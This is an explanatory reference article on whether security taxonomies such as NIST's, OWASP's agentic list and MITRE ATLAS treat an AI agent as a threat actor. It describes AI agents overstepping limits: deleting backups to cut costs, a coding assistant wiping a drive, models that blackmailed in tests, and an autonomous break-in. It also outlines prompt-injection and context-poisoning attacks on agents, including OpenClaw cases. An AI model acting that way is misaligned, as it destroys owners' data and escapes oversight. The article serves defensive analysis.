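# Security threat taxonomies that list the AI system itself as a threat actor

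## What a security taxonomy sorts, and the three roles an AI system can have in it

A security threat taxonomy sorts the ways an organisation's computer systems can be harmed. Security teams use one to plan defences and to describe incidents in terms other teams will recognise. Taxonomies for artificial intelligence first covered attacks on models, such as corrupting a model's training data or stealing the model. Since 2025, several have also covered AI systems that do damage without an attacker, or that continue doing damage after the attacker has gone.

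A prominent case comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. In December 2025 it released a list of ten risks for applications built on AI agents, with "rogue agents" as the tenth. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarised that entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Another entry concerns leaked credentials, a weakness that someone else exploits, but self-directed action suggests that the AI system is itself the threat actor. Whether it is depends on what "threat" and "actor" mean, and on what kind of thing a given taxonomy lists.

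### Threat, vulnerability, risk and threat actor

Much of the working vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, for example by destroying information or cutting off access to it. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, its controls or the procedures around it that a threat source could exploit. Risk depends on how much harm an event would do and how likely it is to happen. If a company keeps its backups in cloud storage and a single account can erase them all without anyone's approval, the account's unchecked power is the vulnerability and the erasure is the threat event. The risk depends on how likely an erasure is and what the company would lose.

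The threat source is whatever causes the event. The term covers both deliberate exploitation of a weakness and situations that trigger one by accident. NIST's online glossary entry *threat source* gives "threat agent" as a synonym, but "agent" here does not refer to AI. One event can have many possible sources. In NIST's example, a provisioning server could go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrative error, a hardware fault or a power failure.

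The NIST guide sorts threat sources into four classes. Adversarial sources are individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on its computers. Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are failures of equipment or software caused by ageing, exhausted resources or conditions outside the expected operating range. Environmental sources are natural disasters and infrastructure failures beyond the organisation's control. Assessors typically estimate the likelihood of an adversarial threat from the adversary's capability, intent and targeting, and the likelihood of the other three from historical records and other evidence. Software appears in this scheme only as something that fails. There is no class for a program that works as built and chooses a destructive step toward its goal, though NIST offers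 the scheme as an example for organisations to adapt, so they could add one.

"Threat actor" is usually a narrower term than "threat source", but definitions differ on how much narrower. NIST's *threat actor* entry in the same glossary quotes several of the institute's publications: "an individual or a group posing a threat", "the source of risk that can result in harmful impact", and "the instigators of risks with the capability to do harm". Only the first suggests human beings, and none of the three mentions intent. STIX, a format for exchanging threat information that the American non-profit MITRE developed, has a stricter definition. Packt's *Practical Threat Intelligence and Data-Driven Threat Hunting* quotes it as covering individuals, groups or organisations "believed to be operating with malicious intent".

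Practitioners commonly speak of three conditions for a threat: intent, capability and opportunity. The threat-intelligence analyst Robert M. Lee, in *Cyber Intelligence Part 5*, describes intent as the desire to target an organisation, capability as the means to do so, such as malware, and opportunity as the opening, such as a vulnerability in software or personnel. In his account, a hostile and well-equipped party is not a threat without an opening. The security vendor Sophos credits this triad to the SANS Institute, a training organisation. NIST lists targeting instead of opportunity, probably because its scheme already counts openings as vulnerabilities. An article in SecurityWeek says that defenders create the opportunity themselves by deploying vulnerable systems.

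In another post, Lee argues that because a threat requires intent, unintentional harm is not a threat, even though it may hurt just as much. He therefore rejects the idea of an unwitting insider threat. He also describes the adversary as "distinctly human", meaning that the threat is the people who intend harm and malware is only their means. Under Lee's definition, no AI agent could be a threat actor, whatever it did. Under NIST's broadest wording, almost any source of risk could be one. Whether intent should count is a separate dispute, which the AI frameworks do not settle by definition alone.

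### What an AI agent adds

The systems discussed here run on a large language model (LLM), software trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in response to an input. An AI agent is a system that uses an LLM to pursue a goal over several steps. It can call tools to run code, send messages or change settings in a cloud account, whereas an LLM on its own can only reply with text. In a 2026 talk, Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, lists the parts of an agent as a model for planning, a memory and tools.

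*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a working cycle in which the agent observes the state of its task, reasons about the goal, selects an action and feeds the result into the next round. A malicious instruction may therefore enter through a document, persist in the agent's memory and lead to an unauthorised action, perhaps much later.

Attackers usually gain control of an agent through prompt injection. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any document the agent opens all reach the model as text, and the model may follow a sentence in the document as though the operator had written it. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) separates two routes. In direct injection, the user is the attacker and supplies the hostile instruction. In indirect injection, the attacker controls outside material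 that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user may notice nothing. The paper also describes "unintentional" injection, where nobody is hostile and an unclear request or a long, drifting conversation overrides the system's instructions. This stretches the term, because an unclear request comes from someone entitled to make it and the problem is how the model interprets it.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or operator intends, and it can occur without an attacker. One form is reward hacking, which Baek and colleagues describe as an agent meeting the measure of success while violating the intent behind it. Chhabra and colleagues cite more alarming forms. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI developer, observed that models with the autonomy to pursue a goal engaged in blackmail or corporate espionage to fulfil it.

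### One deletion, four causes

A company's AI agent manages its cloud storage, and one night the agent deletes the backups. Four different histories could lie behind that event.

| Version | What led to the deletion |
|---|---|
| (a) Poisoned model | An attacker had corrupted the model's training data so that the agent would fail in service. |
| (b) Planted instruction | The agent opened a document in which an attacker had written an order to delete the backups. |
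| (c) Misread request | An employee asked the agent to clear out old files. The agent took this to include the backups, and it had delete rights that its job did not require. |
| (d) Cost-cutting | The operator told the agent to reduce the storage bill, and the agent chose deletion as the way to do it. |

The cost-cutting version comes from PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's summary of the rogue-agents entry in OWASP's list. In one of its scenarios, cost-minimising agents delete production backups because this is the most effective way to reach their goal.

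The storage logs might look the same in all four versions, with one account issuing one command under valid credentials. All four share a vulnerability, the agent's power to delete, but they differ in the source of the threat. In NIST's scheme, the poisoned model and the planted instruction are adversarial, and the attacker is the source. The misread request is accidental if one blames the employee's wording or the administrator who granted the rights, and structural if one blames the software. The cost-cutting version fits no class well, because no person sought the loss and nothing broke. An assessor who files it under structural failure, the nearest class, will rate its range of effects but not the agent's capability, because the scheme rates capability only for adversaries. Yet that capability largely determines what the agent might try next to save money.

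### Four kinds of framework

Security frameworks differ in what counts as an entry, and four kinds matter for AI. In a catalogue of actors, each entry describes a party, such as a criminal gang or a state's hacking unit, with its motives and habits. Organisations use these catalogues to share intelligence about opponents. *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* attributes the focus on adversaries to that purpose, and notes that threats to information technology may also have accidental, environmental, political or economic sources. For the poisoned model and the planted instruction, a catalogue of actors would list the attacker and mention the agent in the notes at most. For the misread request and the cost-cutting, it would have no entry, because nobody involved meets the STIX definition.

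A technique matrix records attack methods in columns. Each column is a tactic, meaning an aim the adversary has at some stage of an attack, and lists the techniques that serve it. The leading example for AI is MITRE ATLAS, which Thoughtworks (2026) describes as a knowledge base of adversarial tactics and techniques targeting AI and machine-learning systems, and as a complement to MITRE's broader ATT&CK framework. Poisoning a model and planting an instruction both fit the format easily. The backup deletion in the cost-cutting version may well resemble a technique already in a matrix, since attackers delete backups too. But a technique is by definition a way for an adversary to reach an aim, so an analyst who tags the cost-cutting deletion with one wrongly implies that the incident had an adversary.

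Trend Micro, another security vendor, described this gap in its 2024 research on "rogue AI". It observed that accidental risk often stems from a weakness rather than from an ATLAS technique or an OWASP vulnerability. It drew instead on a scheme that sorts risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were caused by accident or on purpose, and when. Unlike a technique matrix, such a scheme can list an AI system as the cause of a risk.

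Ranked lists of weaknesses, such as OWASP's, do not need an adversary either. Their entries describe flaws in a system, which exist whether an attacker, a careless user or the agent itself triggers them. The unneeded delete rights in the misread-request version fall under excessive agency, OWASP's name for giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The cost-cutting deletion falls under rogue agents. Trend Micro was writing before OWASP's agentic list appeared, which may explain why it grouped OWASP with ATLAS.

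Even so, most of the ten agentic entries involve an attacker other than the agent. The launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrates them with hidden prompts, leaked credentials, poisoned components and spoofed messages between agents. The format also obscures differences by listing "rogue agents" alongside "supply chain vulnerabilities", as if self-directed action were another product defect. A team can learn from such a list that an agent may go rogue and which mitigations to apply, but not the order of events or who caused them.

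A layered threat model starts from a diagram of the system. Analysts divide the system into layers or components, mark the boundaries where data or authority passes between them, and look for what could go wrong at each. Baek and colleagues built a structural model on this principle from 66 studies, with linked dimensions in place of a stack of layers. They write a threat as

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

where S stands for the parts of the system that the threat affects, B for the boundaries through which it arises or spreads, P for the security properties it violates, and A for the agent architectures in which researchers have tested it. Each slot can hold several labels. For the planted instruction, S would contain reasoning and planning as well as action and tools. B would contain the boundary between the agent and its environment. P would contain the integrity of authorised action, and also availability,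 since the company can no longer get at its backups. A would list the set-ups, such as a single agent or a hierarchy of agents, in which researchers have tried an injection of this type.

None of the four slots requires an attacker, and the cost-cutting deletion could fill most of them just as well, but the framework's scope excludes it. Baek and colleagues include deceptive misalignment only where somebody has induced or implanted it, or where it can be exploited as a security failure, and they do not treat general alignment failures as attacks. They define goal integrity as pursuit of the authorised objective "without adversarial redirection". The cost-cutting agent arguably meets that definition, because its objective was authorised and no adversary redirected it. A framework's scope can exclude an incident that would fit its categories, which is a reason to read the statement of scope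 first.

### Target, tool or actor

Entries of such different kinds do not compare directly. The test used here to compare them is this reference's own, and it applies to one harmful step at a time:

1. Does the step serve an outside party's aim? An outside party is anyone pursuing an aim that the harmed organisation did not authorise. A dishonest employee counts, and so does a criminal who runs an agent of their own.
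2. If it does, is the AI system what the step damages, or what carries the step out? A system that suffers the damage is a target. A system that carries out the step is a tool.
3. If it does not, did the system select the step in pursuit of an objective? If so, it is an actor. If it merely malfunctioned, the incident is a fault.

Under this test, the poisoned model is a target because the attacker damages the model itself. The agent that read the planted instruction is a tool because it deleted the backups for an attacker who wanted them gone. The misread request is a fault, and the unneeded delete rights are the vulnerability that made it harmful. The cost-cutting agent is an actor because nobody wanted the backups destroyed, and the agent itself chose to destroy them to get the smaller bill its operator wanted.

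The line between fault and actor is the hardest to draw, because the agent that misread the request was also pursuing an objective, though the wrong one. One test is to imagine the mistake corrected. If that agent learned that "old files" did not include the backups, it would no longer have a reason to delete them. The cost-cutting agent could have every fact about the storage bill right and still have a reason, because deleting the backups lowers the bill. Arguably this agent misunderstood its request too, since an operator who asks for savings assumes that working backups will be kept. That is a reasonable objection, and investigators will sometimes be unable to tell the two cases apart from logs alone. The test depends on whether the agent took deletion to be the task itself or, like the cost-cutting agent, chose it as a means to the task as worded.

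In this sense, a system "selects" a step when several courses are open and its output settles on one of them as a means to its objective. The word describes behaviour and does not imply a wish to harm. An AI system can therefore be an actor under the test without meeting the condition of intent that Lee and the STIX definition set for a threat actor.

Because the test applies to each step of an incident, one system can be a target first and a tool next. An attacker who poisons a model makes it a target. If the attacker did this to destroy the backups, the agent is a tool by the time it deletes them. If the attacker only wanted the agent to fail, the deletion is just how it failed, and "target" remains the better description. Indirect prompt injection puts the agent in both roles within moments, as the planted text corrupts its instructions and it then acts for the attacker. Two frameworks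 that classify such an incident differently may be describing different steps of it.

In one of the rogue-agent scenarios that PointGuard AI summarises, an agent keeps sending data out of the organisation after defenders have removed the poisoned source that made it start. While the data still reaches the attacker, the agent is a tool, even though the attacker no longer controls the agent. If the data no longer benefits anyone outside the organisation, the classification depends on whether the agent is still choosing steps towards an objective or only repeating a corrupted routine.

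## The AI system as target: MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems (MITRE ATLAS, *ATLAS Data*), is a matrix of techniques for attacking AI. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE created it because conventional security models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. They argue that defenders need to understand how adversaries may target, abuse, manipulate or exploit AI systems. In that description, the AI system is always the adversary's target. Since 2025, however, MITRE has added many entries on AI agents, which it describes as able to make decisions independently. Determining whether any of these entries covers harm that an agent causes without an adversary requires reading the entries themselves.

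### How MITRE built the matrix

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of how intruders behave in conventional computer networks. The changelog entry for the ATLAS website's launch in June 2021 lists 14 of the 16 tactics, and several techniques, as coming from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI* (Arpashree), a guide from the security vendor Akto, names two tactics that have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers gaining access to a model in order to attack it, and AI Attack Staging covers preparing the attack, for instance by crafting inputs that will mislead the model.

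A technique can have sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of it. It also links to mitigations, which might prevent or limit it, and to case studies, which retell an incident or a research demonstration as a sequence of techniques. In context poisoning, for example, an adversary manipulates the text that an agent's language model works from, so that the agent's behaviour changes persistently. *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, a page in MITRE D3FEND, the companion catalogue of defensive measures, reproduces this ATLAS definition. In one sub-technique, the adversary plants the change in the agent's memory, where it survives into later sessions. In another, the adversary plants it in a conversation thread, where it lasts as long as the thread does. In a report on the open-source agent OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) lists context poisoning under persistence, the adversary's aim of keeping a foothold.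 The mitigations in that report include hardening the memory, logging the agent's activity and dividing the agent into separate components.

ATT&CK also profiles the attackers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) counts 182 groups and 61 campaigns in the October 2026 release. The description of the ATLAS data mentions tactics, techniques, mitigations, case studies and unspecified other data, but no list of groups. ATLAS techniques refer to "adversaries" in general, so an entry doesn't have to specify who the adversary is, or even whether it is a person.

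### What counts as evidence

Version 5.0.0, which MITRE dates to September 2025, introduced a rating of the evidence behind each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of maturity:

- **Feasible**: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated**: it has proved effective on a realistic AI-enabled system, either in a demonstration or in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker.
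- **Realized**: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident targeting an AI-enabled system.

Users of the website can now filter the matrix by these levels, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to tell emerging threats from mature ones. Arpashree's claim that every documented technique traces to something that actually happened is true only if laboratory results count, since a technique rated feasible may never have been used outside a laboratory.

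The top rating, "realized", requires that a threat actor used the technique against an AI-enabled system outside a laboratory. If the cost-cutting agent from the backup example did its damage at a real company, the loss would be better evidence of danger than any red-team exercise. Yet the deletion would count as realized only if the agent itself qualified as the threat actor, a term the changelog does not define.

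### Growth since 2021

MITRE's changelog gives totals for the launch and for version 5.0.0. The totals for version 5.1.0, released in November 2025, come from vendors. Arpashree gives all of them, calling the number of techniques approximate, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the same numbers of tactics and techniques.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Source |
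|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2.0.0, June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | not given | 13 | MITRE |
| v5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | MITRE ATLAS |
| v5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 | Arpashree |

The number of techniques almost tripled in four and a half years, while the number of tactics barely changed. MITRE kept finding new methods for much the same adversary aims. The tactic added in November 2025 was Command and Control, which covers the channels an attacker uses to send orders to a compromised system.

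Totals for 2026 are less certain. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives exactly the November figures for version 5.4.0. But Vectra AI dates that version to February 2026 and reports that it added material, and Arpashree names a technique it introduced, so LatticeFlow AI may have carried the older totals forward. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter reported that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. They said the phase of joint work that ended with the April updates had produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. They gave no new totals, and some of those additions may already be in the November figures.

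A technique's number does not show how many techniques the matrix contains. MITRE D3FEND's *Machine Compromise* is numbered 112, but version 5.0.0 already included a technique numbered 86 when the matrix had only 66 techniques.

### The agent techniques

The first large group of agent entries came from a collaboration with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The vendors date the release to October 2025, although MITRE's changelog lists the entries under September. Zenity contributed to 14 of the 15 new techniques and sub-techniques in the release, and all 14 definitions begin with "Adversaries may".

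Four of them change the agent. Three of these are context poisoning and its two sub-techniques. In the fourth, an adversary modifies an agent's configuration files, which affects every agent that shares them and persists after any one of them is gone. Another four are reconnaissance techniques for finding out how an agent is set up, including which data it can reach, which tools it has and which events start it running, such as an incoming email. Adversaries use the remaining six to extract credentials and data. They may take credentials from the agent's configuration or from the internal documents the agent searches. They may also prompt an AI service to retrieve company data, or have an agent send data out through a tool it is allowed to use, for example by putting the data in an email or a customer record.

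Under the target, tool and actor test, the agent is a target when the adversary changes its memory or configuration, and a tool when it fetches or sends data for the adversary. In many attacks it is both, and Arpashree notes that ATLAS case studies almost always describe chains of techniques.

The entries from 2026 follow the same pattern. Zenity describes five techniques from the year's first update:

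- **AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting.** The attacker uses an agent's connected tools, such as a document-sharing service, to collect passwords and access keys stored there. The agent is the means, and the victims are the people and services whose credentials it exposes.
- **AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning.** The attacker leaves false information or hidden instructions where one of the agent's tools will retrieve them. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* adds that the attacker may tailor the content so that common queries bring it up.
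- **AI Agent Clickbait.** The attacker builds a web page that lures a browsing agent into clicking, copying or navigating. According to MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Clickbait*, the agent may then "inadvertently" run malicious code on the user's computer.
- **Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation.** The attacker uses the agent's tools to destroy files.
- **AI Service API.** The attacker hides commands in ordinary traffic to an AI service. The entry grew out of SesameOp, a backdoor that received its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, a programming interface for building AI assistants.

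Zenity illustrates clickbait with a hypothetical company whose procurement team uses a browsing agent to research suppliers. One supplier page contains hidden instructions that look relevant to the task. The agent follows them, downloads a file and opens it with an internal tool, without any employee seeing it. The agent takes these actions itself, but it does so because whoever wrote the page wanted it to.

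Entries with higher numbers give the agent an even larger role. In MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent*, adversaries use an agent already on the victim's system as a channel for their commands, because it can run shell commands and reach the internet. In *Local AI Agent*, also from D3FEND, an adversary who takes control of an agent on someone's machine gains effectively the same access as the agent.

*Deploy AI Agent* comes closest to describing an agent that acts on its own. In MITRE D3FEND's *Deploy AI Agent*, adversaries launch agents inside the victim's environment, give them instructions and tools, and may disable any step at which a user could intervene. The definition allows such an agent some autonomy and the ability to make decisions. PromptRiskDB's *Deploy AI Agent*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, rates the technique as realized and lists no mitigations. The adversary still sets the goal, so the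 agent remains a tool no matter how freely it chooses its steps. The entry has no separate category for steps in which the agent would be an actor.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an AI agent that can carry out tasks across a user's computer and online services. People message it through services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and developers extend it with add-ons called skills. On 9 February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of security incidents involving the agent, the first in a planned series. In it, MITRE says that OpenClaw can decide, act and complete tasks without continuous human oversight.

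MITRE analysed four cases, all from the preceding two weeks or so:

- A security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet. Through them the researcher could read credentials for connected applications, and by prompting the agent in its chat window gained full control of the software container it ran in.
- Researchers published a skill containing a hidden malicious prompt, which allowed them to run code on a user's system. By exploiting weaknesses in the skill registry they made the skill look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour.
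- A researcher showed that one click on a crafted link could change OpenClaw's settings, switch off its requests for user confirmation and lead to control of the host computer.
- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page whose hidden instructions imitated the agent's internal control markers. The agent ran a script that planted further instructions in its future prompts, after which the researchers could send it commands from a remote server.

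MITRE mapped these cases to techniques under nine tactics, from initial access to impact. The most common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. MITRE also reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", though it rated the techniques it mapped as already demonstrated or realized elsewhere. In MITRE's assessment, the most dangerous exploits may include abuse of the trust, settings and autonomy that make the agent useful, as well as low-level bugs. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes the outcome as a set of "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on".

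Security researchers played the adversary in all four cases. The maturity scale accepts demonstrations, so ATLAS is not purely a record of what criminals and states have done. The agent's independence makes little difference to the analysis, because MITRE treats the ability to decide without oversight as something attackers can exploit. Each chain of events therefore begins with what somebody did to the agent or through it. Users of ATLAS inherit this approach. For example, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which the project's community maintains, documents "adversarial threats" to the agent and its skill marketplace.

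Some of the weaknesses MITRE lists, however, do not depend on an attacker. OpenClaw required no approval for destructive operations such as deleting files. It stored web pages, user commands and the output of skills in the same memory, without recording how much to trust each. MITRE lists the missing approval as a weakness because an attacker might influence the agent through old, untrusted memories, but an agent that misunderstood its owner could do the same damage.

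### The four deletions in the matrix

ATLAS easily covers the poisoned model, version (a) of the backup example. Data poisoning was in the matrix long before agents were. If the company got the corrupted model from a supplier, an analyst can also use *AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model*, which MITRE applied to OpenClaw because the agent relies on an outside language model without checking its training. If the attacker aimed to destroy the backups, data destruction also applies.

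The planted instruction, version (b), fits even more closely. The attacker places a document where the agent will retrieve it, which is tool data poisoning. The agent reads the document and follows its instruction, which is indirect prompt injection. It then deletes the backups with a tool it is permitted to use. This matches MITRE D3FEND's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, in which adversaries invoke an agent's tool to destroy data and so interrupt access to systems and services. An analyst could write up the whole incident as a case study, with every step matched to a technique.

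No ATLAS technique in MITRE's published definitions covers the misread request (c) or the cost-cutting (d). Data destruction comes nearest, but neither the employee in (c) nor the operator in (d) wanted the backups gone. The agent itself might count as the "adversary", since the definition does not mention human beings, but the purpose in the definition still would not match, because the cost-cutting agent was trying to make storage cheaper, not to interrupt anyone's access to data.

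The case studies that MITRE, Zenity and Arpashree describe do not fill the gap either, because they all involve an attacker or a researcher playing one. In "Financial Transaction Hijacking with an AI Assistant as Insider", for example, an attacker manipulates Microsoft 365 Copilot so that a user who asks for a supplier's bank details receives the attacker's instead. The assistant is an insider because of its access, but it serves the attacker's aim.

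Mitigations carry over better. For data destruction in OpenClaw, MITRE recommends four:

| Mitigation | Effect in versions (c) and (d) |
|---|---|
| Generative AI guardrails | Little, if they look for malicious content, because neither request contains any |
| Restricting tool use on untrusted data | Little, because the agent acted on requests from people entitled to make them |
| Limiting the agent's tool permissions | Prevents (c), where the job did not require delete rights; less help in (d) if saving money legitimately involves deleting some files |
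| Human approval of agent actions | Can prevent both, if the person approving notices that the files are backups |

Arpashree estimates, without giving a source, that about 70% of ATLAS mitigations correspond to controls that organisations already run. Measures such as limited permissions work regardless of who or what causes a deletion. A team that adopts them because of ATLAS may therefore also be protected against an agent's own choices, but it would have to work that out for itself because MITRE lists them as defences against an adversary.

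No entry in which the agent is itself the adversary has come to light in MITRE's releases since July 2026.

### Should ATLAS cover agents without adversaries?

One argument for the present scope is that these catalogues are meant to help defenders prepare for real attacks. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", and Thoughtworks values ATLAS because it rests on research into real incidents. A catalogue of every harmful thing an agent might do would be long and speculative, and defenders would find it harder to decide what to prepare for. Techniques also need to be repeatable. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks that let defenders stage known attacks, such as prompt injection against a company chatbot, to test whether their protections hold. An organisation can plant the same instruction in every test, but it may not be able to make an agent misread a request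 the same way twice.

Arpashree also argues that ATLAS can limit itself to adversaries because organisations can combine it with OWASP's lists of application weaknesses and with standards for managing AI risk. On this view, an agent that deletes backups to save money is a serious problem, but it belongs in a different document.

ATLAS already accepts techniques that have worked only in a laboratory, which weakens the argument from observation. Researchers have observed agents choosing harmful steps in tests, and this seems to meet the standard of evidence for "feasible". By July 2026 there was also evidence from outside the laboratory. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states of an OpenAI model's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face that "No human directed the attack". The requirement of an adversary keeps such behaviour out of the matrix,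 and more evidence will not remove that requirement. MITRE could reasonably keep it, but would have to justify it by the purpose of the catalogue rather than by a shortage of observations.

Complaints about gaps in ATLAS need checking against the current entries, since the matrix changes every month. Arpashree objects that no technique is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. That appears to be true of the titles, but MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* expressly includes tools that an agent reaches through MCP connections, so a team dealing with a compromised MCP tool has an entry to use. Trend Micro's 2024 complaint that accidental risk often does not stem from an ATLAS technique still applies. The agent entries described here all came later, but none covers accidental risk because each involves an adversary.

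IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports a related criticism of ATT&CK. After mapping 832 banned accounts to the framework, Anthropic concluded that it does not fully capture what makes AI-enabled attackers dangerous. That criticism concerns human attackers with better tools. Some researchers have proposed separate matrices of agent behaviour for agents that act without an attacker.

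The gap matters most when an organisation uses ATLAS to measure how well protected it is. Zenity suggests assessing the maturity of a security programme partly by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques that its monitoring covers. A company could reach 100% on that measure without considering that its storage agent might delete the backups to save money. Zenity also advises security leaders to ask what happens if an agent behaves "unexpectedly, or maliciously", but all five techniques it presents with that advice begin with an attacker.

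## The AI system as tool: hijacked agents and AI-assisted attackers

Attackers can use an AI system as a tool in two ways. An outsider can take over an organisation's own agent and turn it against the organisation, as in the backup example, where the outsider uses a planted instruction to hijack the storage agent. Or an attacker can run an AI system, or rent access to one, and direct it at other people's networks. The head of the security company Indusface draws a similar distinction in Business Standard's *Security will become a prerequisite for scaling AI*, between company agents that someone manipulates and "adversarial AI agents" that attackers deploy themselves.

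A hijacked agent already has permissions in the victim's systems, so much of what it does for the attacker looks like its normal work, whereas an attacker's own AI system has to break in from outside. Some cases fall between the two. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole a victim's access keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

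### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate rights and someone without those rights tricks it into using them. Suppose a payroll program is allowed to write to any file in the finance folder, and it lets employees choose the file name for a saved payslip. An employee with no access to the folder enters the name of the salary ledger, and the program overwrites the ledger. The computer checked that the program was allowed to write to the ledger, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

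The storage agent that obeys a planted instruction is a deputy of this kind. The attacker has no right to delete the backups, but the agent does, so the storage service accepts its command. Agents are easier to confuse than payroll programs. An outsider can mislead a payroll program only through the few inputs its programmers left open, while any text an agent reads might redirect it. Galileo's vendor guide *OWASP ASI01* makes this point about EchoLeak, an attack on an AI assistant. The assistant could not tell its operator's instructions from the attacker's, so the attack worked without breaching a firewall or stealing credentials.

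One agent can also confuse another. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, a malicious research assistant sends a financial assistant a reply containing a news summary and hidden instructions. The financial assistant then buys ten shares without authorisation, and the user sees only the summary. The financial assistant is the confused deputy because it alone had the right to trade.

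### Goal hijack, tool misuse and privilege abuse

The first three entries in OWASP's agentic list cover most of what can happen to a hijacked agent. Published explanations of the entries show that only the first consistently requires an attacker, although OWASP's press release for the list presented all three as ways for attackers to subvert agents (OWASP, 2025).

**ASI01, agent goal hijack.** Snyk's *Agent goal hijack*, a lesson from a security vendor, defines this as an attacker manipulating an agent's goal or objective through prompts, malicious data or forged messages. According to Snyk, traditional prompt injection alters a single output, while a goal hijack redirects behaviour over many steps. Lumenova AI (2026) includes manipulation of the agent's choice of tasks and its "decision pathways". Under this definition, an attacker can hijack an agent without changing its stated objective,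 for example by persuading an agent that is preparing a quarterly report to send the draft to an outside address for checking. In all these cases, the threat actor is the attacker, who uses the agent as a tool.

**ASI02 (tool misuse and exploitation)** covers agents that use legitimate, authorised tools in unsafe, unintended or harmful ways, even if they stay within their permissions, according to Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation*. A tool here is software an agent can call, such as a file manager or a database. The causes Snyk lists include ambiguous instructions, prompt injection, unsafe delegation and flawed planning. Of these, only prompt injection normally involves an attacker. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* lists just two causes, an attacker's input or the agent's own incorrect reasoning.

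Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* illustrates the entry with a December 2025 case that had no attacker. A developer asked Google's AI coding assistant to clear a project's cache of temporary files, and the assistant deleted everything on the drive, including photos and documents. Adversa AI attributes the loss to a misinterpreted instruction. Under the target, tool and actor test, this is a fault, like the misread request in the backup example.

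OWASP's earlier work treated tool misuse more narrowly. Briefly's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI* summarises a list of fifteen threats in which tool misuse meant attackers manipulating agents into abusing authorised tools. The newer entry, ASI02, still covers agents that stay within their permissions, but an attacker is now only one possible cause. The broader definition is more useful for prevention, since a rule against deleting whole drives works whatever the cause. However, it makes attacks harder to count, because an incident filed under ASI02 may not involve an attacker.

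**ASI03, identity and privilege abuse.** Agents act with authority that people delegate to them, but Snyk's *Identity and privilege abuse* notes that they often have no distinct identity for administrators to govern. An agent that works for a finance director may inherit all her rights and keep her credentials after the task ends. If it later uses them to answer a junior employee's question, the access log may show only the director's name. Snyk describes an attacker who exploits cached credentials, chains of delegation or trust between agents to gain privileges or impersonate another agent. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* instead summarises the entry as agents that "unintentionally reuse, escalate, or leak" access they have inherited, which may involve no threat actor, only badly designed permissions.

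The three entries can apply to the same incident. When the storage agent follows the planted instruction, the attacker has hijacked its goal, and the agent misuses an authorised tool to delete the backups. If its permission to delete them came from an administrator's account it should no longer have been using, the incident is also privilege abuse. An OWASP code therefore identifies something that went wrong, but an investigator still has to establish who caused it.

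### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

The largest body of evidence here on AI-assisted attackers comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, extracted the attack methods, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK they used.

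Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Far fewer used it to move around inside a network they had already entered.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing attack capabilities | 69% |
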